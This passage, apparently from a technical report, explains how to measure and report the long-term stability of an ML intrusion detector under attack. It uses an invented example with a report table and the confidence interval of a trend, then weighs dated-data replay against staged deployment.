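Workshop participants also asked how to set a baseline for measuring decline, and stressed the need for thresholds that would trigger a review or correction. Systems spread over many machines keep their logs in different places, which makes incidents hard to reconstruct. Vendors release new features faster than operators can set up checks for them. Participants didn't agree on how often to monitor, or on whether a schedule or an event such as an update should trigger a new evaluation. The publication records what practitioners said and doesn't measure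 how common each problem is.

### What a stability report should contain

The following scheme uses an invented intrusion detector as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Period covered | 12 weeks, from 2 March to 24 May |
| Attack episodes | 14 episodes of 1 to 9 hours, 61 hours in total |
| Results per window | Detection and false-alarm rates for each day, with the number of labelled inputs |
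| Worst window | 60 percent accuracy for six hours on 18 April |
| Trend, with its interval | −0.05 points a week (95 percent interval −0.14 to 0.04) |
| Retraining and version changes | Retrained every Monday; new software version on 4 May |
| Time to detect and recover | Longest episode: noticed after 5 hours, repaired after 6 |
| Period claimed | The next 12 weeks, with weekly retraining and no new type of attack |

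The number of attack episodes matters more than the number of attacked inputs. One nine-hour flood may contain a million hostile requests but tests only once whether the system withstands a flood and recovers. Even a system that gets through ten independent episodes without failing could still fail in up to about a quarter of future episodes, by the calculation for tests without failures.

The trend needs an interval because a flat-looking line can hide a substantial decline. For $n$ weekly results that scatter around a straight line with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the weekly slope is

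$$\text{SE}_{\text{slope}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(n^2 - 1)/12}}.$$

With 12 weeks and a scatter of 0.5 points, the standard error of the slope is 0.042 points a week. The interval in the table uses a multiplier of 2.23, from Student's t distribution. At its lower end, −0.14 points a week, accuracy would fall by more than 7 points in a year. Twelve weeks with no significant decline therefore don't support a claim of stability over a year, even if the trend stays linear. Extending the test to 24 weeks would narrow the interval to about a third of its width. If neighbouring weeks are correlated, the intervals are wider.

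The report should give retraining dates, because retraining may be what kept accuracy stable. A detector that kept its accuracy for 12 weeks while being retrained on fresh labels every Monday might have lost ten percentage points without them. The result then supports a claim of stability only for the detector with weekly labelling and retraining, and a buyer who can't supply weekly labels shouldn't rely on it. If the software changed during the test, the results from before and after the change come from different systems, and the report should give both.

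Faster detection and recovery make a service more stable without making the model more robust, because they shorten the time during which an attack lowers accuracy. In the example of the week with six bad hours, accuracy fell by 37 points for 6 of 168 hours, so the average drop was $37 \times 6/168 = 1.3$ points. If the operator had noticed the problem after one hour instead of five and still needed an hour to fix it, the fall would have lasted two hours and the average drop would have been 0.4 points.

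### When months of testing would delay a release

Developers can reasonably object that a 12-week test is too slow when a model may be replaced within months. Delaying a security product until its stability results are in may also leave customers using a worse one.

One faster method is to replay dated data. The developer trains the model on data up to a certain day, then feeds it later data in order, retraining it on the schedule planned for real use and delaying labels as long as they would be delayed in practice. This can test the model against years of drift in a few hours. The malware studies used this method to cover a decade. Adding an attack to every time window would show whether the accuracy drop grows as the model ages.

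A replay leaves out the attackers' response to the new detector, because the recorded attackers were reacting to older defences. It also leaves out software faults that take weeks to appear and any future change unlike those in the recording. If a language model was trained on text from last year, its training text may also describe the attacks in a recording from two years ago, which breaks the rule that training data must be older than test data.

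In a staged deployment, a developer releases the system to a small share of users and expands the release as results come in. This tests the actual software on current data. Rao and colleagues count even partial operation as deployment, so monitoring should begin with the first stage. Developers can start by running the model alongside the existing system without acting on the model's answers, which protects users from its mistakes. Attackers can't learn from the model's decisions at that point because they can't observe them.

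The early stages of a staged release include few attacks. The invented detector in the cost example received 100 hostile connections a day, so a stage with 1 percent of the traffic would include about one. Attackers also have little reason to study a defence that protects so few targets, and may start only after the full release. The first users may differ from later ones, and a system that handles 1 percent of the traffic well may slow down when it has to handle all of it.

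Developers can combine the two methods and release on time if they limit the claim to the period and conditions tested so far. After replaying two years of data and running a four-week first stage, they could report how the model's performance changed over the past data and that it had no serious failure during the stage's limited use. They could then extend the claimed period as they test more windows, and repeat the attack test after each change to the model.
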